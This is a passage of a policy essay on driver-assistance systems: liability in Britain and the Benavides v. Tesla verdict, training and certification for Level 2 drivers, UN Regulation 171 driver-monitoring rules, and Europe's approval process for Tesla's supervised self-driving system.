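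Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate.

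| Situation in Great Britain | Who can face prosecution for how the car drives | Who first compensates a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 system on | The driver | The driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault |
| Authorised self-driving feature on | Not the user-in-charge | The car's insurer |

Under the commissions' reasoning, people are protected from blame for failing to monitor only if their car does not need monitoring. A Level 2 driver, who has the harder job, gets no immunity. This is consistent, because a car that needs a driver's attention should have someone legally bound to provide it. But if a manufacturer replaced an authorised traffic-jam system with a hands-free Level 2 system, as BMW has done in its range, a British buyer would lose the immunity and have to monitor the car at higher speeds.

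### What the jury decided in Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have dealt with Level 2 systems directly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's maximum speed on that road was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

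The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He admitted that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to respond to stop signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, so this was not a case of attention fading despite a driver's best efforts.

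McGee also had plenty of warning about his own habits. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, about once every four days. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. That record is a strong reason to hold him at fault for switching the system on, if any driver can be at fault for that.

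But Tesla had the same record and did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on this kind of road, although the manual said it was for motorways and similar roads.

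Tesla argued that McGee's admissions made him the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the way most favourable to the victims, so she ruled only that a jury should hear the case.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the victims. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. The jury also awarded Benavides's estate $19.5 million from Tesla and added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Before the trial, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, on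 Marquette University Law School's blog, had suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame the designers of such a system than its flawed users, but this jury put about two-thirds of the responsibility on the user.

The verdict fits the conclusion that blame should not rest on the driver alone, but it is weak support for the argument from fairness. The jurors only had to find that a defect or an inadequate warning had contributed to the crash, not that McGee was unable to monitor.

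Tesla's defence is partly persuasive. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The victims' lawyers had pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups warn that cars designed to brake for hazards outside their lane would also brake for hazards that do not exist, and might be hit by other vehicles. That is a fair objection to requiring such braking, but not to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads.

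Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation lawyer argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, noting that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. The jury's division of fault cannot show this by itself, because it compares the two parties and does not measure how badly either behaved. Among other arguments, Tesla contends that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million.

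The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek reports that a bill to limit the liability of makers of driver assistance systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### How training would shift the blame

Training could make it fairer to blame drivers if it gave them abilities they lacked. But it might give them a certificate and few new abilities, in which case it would be easier to blame them but no fairer.

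Suppose that a training course raises the share of failures that drivers catch from 60% to 65%. That improvement is worth having, but trained drivers would still miss 35% of failures, and after each miss a manufacturer's lawyer could show that the driver had passed a course in catching them. If a court treated passing the course as proof of ability, trained drivers would face more blame for missing failures that they were only slightly better able to catch than before.

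The Florida case suggests how this could happen. Under Florida law, a manufacturer has no duty to warn people of a danger they already know about, and Tesla argued that McGee knew the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom said the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to a reasonable person. If McGee had taken a course that covered this danger and signed a record of attendance, Tesla would have had a better defense against the claim that it failed to warn him.

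The lack of training also counted against Tesla. McGee had never received any, and Tesla's experts acknowledged that drivers learn Autopilot mainly by trial and error. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and expert witness for the victims, said that inadequate warnings and training had contributed to the crash, and the judge allowed the jury to hear this opinion. So manufacturers have a legal reason to offer training even if it does little to improve monitoring.

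A driver who has taken a course cannot fairly claim ignorance of what it taught. If McGee had learned that his car might not stop for a parked vehicle, he could not reasonably have counted on it to do so. But a trained driver can still fairly say he was unable to keep watch, unless the course made him able to, and researchers have shown gains in knowledge much more clearly than gains in sustained monitoring. A certificate would justify blaming a driver for a lapse only if it recorded how often that driver caught unannounced failures after a long, quiet drive. Many drivers might fail such a test, so a company that both sells the cars and defends against the lawsuits has a reason to prefer an easier one.

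## Alternatives to training, and what regulators require

Besides training drivers, carmakers and regulators can change the car or what they ask of the person in it. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the options into six "solution areas", which are the six responses that the Dutch researchers listed after their meeting with the examiners.

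### Six ways to deal with poor monitoring

| Solution area | The paper's short form | Example | Publications recommending it (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | "just don't do it" | Ford and Waymo chose to skip automation that a person must constantly supervise | 2 (6%) |
| Reduce the role objectively | "don't do it as much" | The car hands back control at set intervals | 20 (59%) |
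| Reduce the role subjectively | "do it without drivers having to know about it" | Driver and car steer together, so the driver still feels in charge | 6 (18%) |
| Condition the behaviour | "make or find drivers who do it better" | Training, selecting suitable people, or awarding points for good driving | 15 (44%) |
| Support the driver's thinking | "focus on internal mental constructs" | A clear display of what the automation is doing and whether it has failed | 30 (88%) |
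| Use the surroundings and the task | "focus on external task/environment factors" | The car holds its lane more loosely when it is less capable, so the driver can feel it | 23 (68%) |

Three of the paper's authors, all doctoral students, skimmed each publication and chose the areas that best fitted its conclusions. The last column counts a publication if at least one of them ranked that area first or second, so most publications count toward more than one area. The paper itself gives rounded shares, from around 70% or more for the last two areas to under about 5% for avoiding the role.

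The examiners' preferred answer, not having drivers monitor at all, is therefore almost missing from this literature. Its absence is weak evidence against it. Cabrall and colleagues searched for work on "keeping" attention or engagement in supervisory control and, as they suggest themselves, someone who thinks nobody should supervise has little reason to write about how to keep supervisors engaged.

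The other shares are rough too. All three students made the same first choice for only six of the 34 publications, and their agreement was "fair" on a standard measure. Only two of the publications were about cars. Most dealt with drones, power plants, aircraft and missile defence, whose operators are professionals. An employer can order a drone operator to take a course, so training is a more natural recommendation for such professionals than for car owners.

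One alternative that looks promising is to have drivers take over from the automation at intervals. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored better after the automation had temporarily returned control to them. A car could ask for ten minutes of manual driving every half-hour, much as many cars already suggest rest breaks. In another experiment, which switched control every 15 to 60 seconds, the shortest cycles improved performance but made people work harder, so the timing matters. Merat and colleagues found that drivers controlled a simulated car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away. The drawback is commercial, since people pay for these systems so that they don't have to steer.

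A stranger alternative is to make drivers feel less supported than they are. The designer Donald Norman suggested making a car feel loose and wobbly, while keeping it precisely under control, so that its driver would take more care. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that some would call this deception, and that carmakers would not want customers to think worse of their products.

They also warn against expecting too much from training. Many classic vigilance experiments used young, highly trained and motivated operators, whose attention still declined. In a 1991 study, practice reduced the decline but did not remove the difference between older and younger people. This is discouraging if older drivers will be among the main users of automated cars.

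### How a driver-monitoring system works

A driver-monitoring system uses cameras or other sensors to check whether the driver is attentive, and warns them if not. Cabrall and colleagues left these systems out of their six areas because the systems react only after inattention has begun. They also compared seven Level 2 systems on sale in about 2017. Most used the steering wheel to gauge attention. Only General Motors' system pointed a camera at the driver, and Infiniti's did not seem to react to inattention.

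Regulators now ask for much more. UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions under which authorities in Europe and many other countries approve Level 2 systems. The original text, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the car to check both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. The hands count as off when they leave the steering wheel, and the eyes count as off when the driver's gaze or head is turned away from everything that matters for driving. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away.

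If the driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car has to respond in stages. These are the latest times allowed, with the distance a car covers at 130 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 180 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
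| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering at once | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

Drivers get more time when they take their hands off the wheel. The first request to hold it comes after five seconds, or ten if the camera can confirm that the driver is watching the road, and a stronger request follows within another ten seconds.

These limits are strict by the standards of 2017, when a Tesla switched on its hazard lights 37 seconds after its first warning, but they are still long compared with the time a driver has in an emergency. The drivers on Volvo's test track had about three seconds between seeing the obstacle and reaching it, so a driver could look away and crash before the first warning was due.

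Short glances are also hard to police. The driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, so someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96% of the time not watching the road. The regulation directs manufacturers to address repeated short glances, for instance by requiring a longer look back, but it leaves the details to them.

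The rule is also lenient with repeat offenders. It requires manufacturers to lock drivers out for the rest of a trip for prolonged inattention only if the car has had to begin more than one emergency stop. Under this minimum requirement, a driver who fails to respond once could switch the system back on.

### What the cameras miss

Some Tesla owners sleep while the car drives, even though sleep ought to be the easiest kind of inattention to detect. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that an NBC News investigation found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or not paying attention as the car drove, including 17 from 2026. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that as it has improved "the taboo has fallen away". Owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front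 of the lens.

The videos don't show how common this is, since people film what is unusual, and some of the 43 drivers were distracted rather than asleep. But they do show that drivers can get around the camera. Training would probably not have helped in the worst cases, because someone who props up a photograph of their own face already knows they are supposed to be watching.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, has asked the transportation secretary whether Tesla's camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. This is a good objection because tiredness makes monitoring harder, and a drowsy driver who follows the advice has less to do and may fall asleep.

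A more basic problem is that the cameras can't directly tell when a driver is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else. Regulation 171 says that a monitoring system looks for physical signs and "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, makes the same point in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026).

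This limits what a carmaker can prove with its own monitoring data. *Article 39*, Tesla's case to European regulators, analyses 513 million lane changes that the company's system made in North America. The monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, and Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers were highly attentive. But the figure includes only the inattention that the monitor detected. Drivers who were daydreaming, or who had fooled the monitor with a photograph, would count as attentive.

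Tesla also reports that, depending on the type of road, its cars had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system on than when people drove them by hand with the usual safety features. Collisions are a better measure because they reflect how the driver and the car perform together, regardless of what the camera detects. But Tesla concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may switch the system on where driving is easy.

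US investigators take a less favourable view of such systems. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board linked two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system to drivers' overreliance on it. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* quotes the board's conclusion that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

### Whether a camera can replace a course

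Unlike a course, a camera works on every trip, responds within seconds, and monitors everyone who drives the car, including a spouse, second owner or renter. In Volvo's experiments, warnings eliminated very long glances away from the road. For keeping drivers' eyes on the road, a good camera is probably a better use of money than lessons.

But drivers on the same test track looked at the obstacle and hit it. A camera can't teach a driver what a failure looks like or that the car won't brake for a rubbish bag. An invented example shows how a camera and a training course could complement each other. Suppose drivers miss 100 failures, 60 because they were looking away and 40 even though they were watching. The camera prevents three-quarters of the first group of misses, and the course prevents a quarter of the second.

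| | Missed while looking away | Missed while watching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Course only | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Camera only | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Both | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The camera prevents many more misses than the course does. The course prevents ten misses with or without the camera, but those ten are a larger share of the misses that remain when the camera is there (18%, compared with 10% without it). A better camera would therefore be a reason for courses to teach less about putting the phone away and more about when to step in.

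The roles of training and attention monitoring overlap somewhat. DeGuzman's responsibility-focused video reduced long glances even among drivers who were already getting warnings from an attention monitor, so instruction may improve attention beyond what the camera achieves alone. Drivers may also need to learn what the warnings mean. The new Tesla owners in the month-long trial learned to tug the wheel when prompted, and a driver who never gets a warning could easily conclude that they are monitoring well.

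### What carmakers must tell drivers

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to offer free material besides the manual, such as a video or a website, in language that a non-technical reader can follow. The material must explain the driver's responsibility, what the system can and cannot do, how to override it, and how the car checks for inattention. Messages in the car must encourage drivers to understand their own tasks as well as the system's state. Manufacturers may not describe a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities.

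The drafters write that the regulation sets no requirements for drivers and cannot guarantee that they will read or understand the material.

The regulation's introduction says that work on the regulation had shown a need to ensure that drivers know enough to use these systems properly. It mentions two ways to do this, both of which the regulation leaves to others: improving drivers' education and reassessing them, and standardising controls and messages so that a driver who knows one car can use another.

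Manufacturers are under some commercial pressure to inform people well. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also grades assistance systems. The grade depends partly on the clarity of consumer information and the quality of driver monitoring, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*. This may persuade manufacturers to write better guides, but it can't ensure that owners read them.

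Regulators are relying less on drivers keeping their hands on the wheel and more on cameras that monitor them. In January 2026 a UN working party, GRVA, endorsed rules that let cars drive hands-off on motorways and begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. When GRVA discussed changes to the regulation, Norway's representative welcomed stricter driver monitoring but feared that the wider permissions would bring these systems too close to automated driving, according to the minutes.

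Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel may sacrifice less than it seems to, since having to hold it made no detectable difference on Volvo's test track. Norway's concern is harder to dismiss, because a car that overtakes by itself gives its driver one less reason to pay attention while the driver's legal duties stay the same.

### Europe's vote on Tesla's system

Tesla's system is the first big test of these rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. Because the system did not fully comply with Regulation 171, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers technology that existing rules do not allow for if it is at least as safe. About a dozen other EU countries have since accepted the Dutch approval.

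Tesla asked for five exemptions from Regulation 171. Two of them, one for motorways and one for other roads, would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and omit requests to hold the wheel, provided that it can monitor the driver visually. A third would let the car start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver for inattention, which the regulation forbids. There can be good reasons for this, such as a lane that is about to end, but it means the car may change lanes when it has detected that nobody is supervising.

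Popa reports that Dutch drivers have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. While it is on, sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. RDW explains that drivers who ignore the system's warnings temporarily lose access to it.

The quiz is the nearest thing in Europe to compulsory training for a Level 2 system, and it avoids the poor attendance that makes most courses ineffective. Tesla says its driver education informs users of the system's capabilities and limitations. A quiz straight after a tutorial can test whether people have understood this information, but not whether they will be watching the road three months later.

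ETSC asked the Dutch minister how RDW had assessed overreliance "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". The published evidence only partly answers this. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of its own tests, on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared ordinary Teslas with test vehicles that had the new system. Tesla calls its European test cars an "engineering fleet", so the people supervising them were presumably staff. If so, the evidence covers how the car performs when supervised by someone like a professional safety driver, but the approval lets anyone with an ordinary licence supervise it.

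Customers' driving has since provided more useful data. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". At the German accident rate that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin used, ordinary cars would have had about 16 injury accidents over that distance. RDW does not define "relevant", however. The record is impressive if the word covers every injury accident, but much less so if it covers only those that RDW attributed to the software.

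The distance also averages only 600 kilometres per car, perhaps ten hours of driving. Most of these owners were still getting used to the system, and the field trials suggest that attention can slip after the first weeks. RDW now requires safety reports from Tesla monthly instead of yearly, which should help reveal such a decline if the reports include how often drivers look away.

RDW seems to have become slightly less confident in the system's safety. When it announced the approval, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate in June, it wrote "at least as safe".

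Other governments pressed for changes. The car now requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h and warns inattentive drivers earlier, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts.

EU countries may vote on Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which at first opposed the system, will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the vote succeeds, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. If it fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months, Jakobi reports.

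The changes governments obtained concern speed, keeping hands on the wheel, warnings and the product's name. As far as published accounts show, no government made approval depend on drivers learning to monitor the system.

### Lessons, tests and licences

Governments could also require training through driving licences. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended in 2017 that driving lessons teach the proper use of automated systems and that driving tests cover it. The EU's new driving licence directive, adopted in October 2025, adds driver assistance systems to what learners must know. Member states have four years to apply it, and the Netherlands has already added the subject to its theory exam.

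SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, describes a 2020 study that reviewed the literature and consulted interested groups. The study concluded that custom training for drivers of self-driving vehicles could be worthwhile but need not become part of driving lessons or licence requirements. SWOV adds that research should continue so that any need to change the requirements becomes clear in time. In the same passage, it cites driving examiners' unanimous wish for more attention to common assistance systems, but not the 2018 group's unanimous advice against having drivers monitor.

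The case for training drivers separately from the licence is mostly practical. A licence requirement reaches people at 18, perhaps ten years before they buy a car with Level 2 automation, and misses everyone who already has a licence. A course that comes with the car reaches people when they need it and can cover the system they will use. But a voluntary course reaches just the people who choose to take it, as the European motoring clubs found, and licence training is the only course that every new driver has to take.

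China has concentrated on what carmakers say about their assistance systems. In April 2025 its industry ministry told them to make the systems' limits clear, stop exaggerating, and inform users properly.

| Rule or recommendation | Binding on drivers? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | No | Only informs, though the car enforces looking at the road |
| Tutorial and quiz for Tesla's system in the Netherlands | Yes, before first use | Teaches system limits |
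| Dutch theory exam | Yes, for new drivers | Teaches how systems work and their limits |
| EU driving licence directive | Yes, for new drivers, once in force nationally | Teaches about the systems |
| German ethics commission | No, a recommendation | Would teach handling, which could include monitoring |
| 2020 study reported by SWOV | No, a recommendation | Favours custom training and leaves its content open |
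| Chinese ministry's instruction of 2025 | No, it addresses carmakers | Only informs |

None of the binding rules requires drivers to show that they can monitor an automated driving system, and an ordinary exam could hardly establish this. Authorities have chosen to teach and test what is easy to examine, which the training experiments found to be least closely tied to how people drive.

### A certificate for Level 2 drivers

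*Certified to Drive* (Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal, 2025) goes further, with two proposals for US state governments. The milder one is that states add short official videos and documents on what the systems can do, with quizzes, to their existing driver education. The stronger one is compulsory training and certification, in both theory and practice, for anyone who uses a Level 2 system. Drivers would renew the certificate every few years, or after a significant update to the car.

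The training would cover system limits and let people practise recognising when to intervene, so it would teach part of monitoring. The proposal includes nothing on staying attentive for an hour when no intervention is needed.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue by analogy with other industries, where disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes led to better training. They accept that the 737 MAX also had design faults, which weakens the comparison because one could equally conclude that regulators should have made Boeing fix the aircraft. They suggest that accident rates among certified operators could support the policy, but they don't provide any. One study they cite in favour of demonstration drives found that the drives increased people's trust as well as their knowledge, and more trust may be a drawback in a driver who is supposed to stay alert.

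They acknowledge the difficulties of a compulsory scheme, starting with cost. If all of Tesla's roughly 1.7 million subscribers took the European clubs' three-and-a-half-hour course, with two trainees to an instructor, the teaching would take about 3 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,000 instructors. That is a lot, but feasible for a company or a large country. Training drivers of other brands would add to the total.

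Whether a training course would be worth the money depends on how many crashes it would prevent, which nobody has measured. Suppose the course costs $200 per driver, including the driver's time, and its effect lasts three years. If an average crash costs $100,000, the course pays for itself when it prevents one crash for every 500 people trained. If one driver in 100 would otherwise crash in those three years after missing a failure of the automation, the course would have to prevent a fifth of these crashes. A good course might do this, but no experiment has come close to testing it.

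Enforcement is difficult because a police officer can't see from outside whether a car is steering itself. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest making the certificate a condition of insurance. Insurers would then often discover a missing certificate only after a crash, and if they refused to pay, an injured pedestrian could lose compensation because the driver wasn't certified. Offering discounts to certified drivers would avoid this, but would make the scheme voluntary again. By the paper's count, 37 states already require insurers to offer discounts to people who complete approved defensive driving courses.

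The car could enforce the rule more simply by keeping the system off until the driver has qualified, as Teslas do in the Netherlands. It would have to recognise who is driving, or one qualified person could unlock the system for the whole household. The camera that tracks the driver's eyes could in principle also identify the driver, but this would reduce privacy somewhat.

The hardest problem is deciding what to teach. A certificate earned in one car may be misleading in another, and the paper's proposal to renew it after every significant update would be unworkable for a car whose software changes every month or two. States could instead divide the material. Drivers have the same duties in every Level 2 car, so they could learn them once, along with practice in stepping in early. Manufacturers should teach the limits of a particular system in the car, through a short lesson repeated whenever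 an update changes how the system fails.
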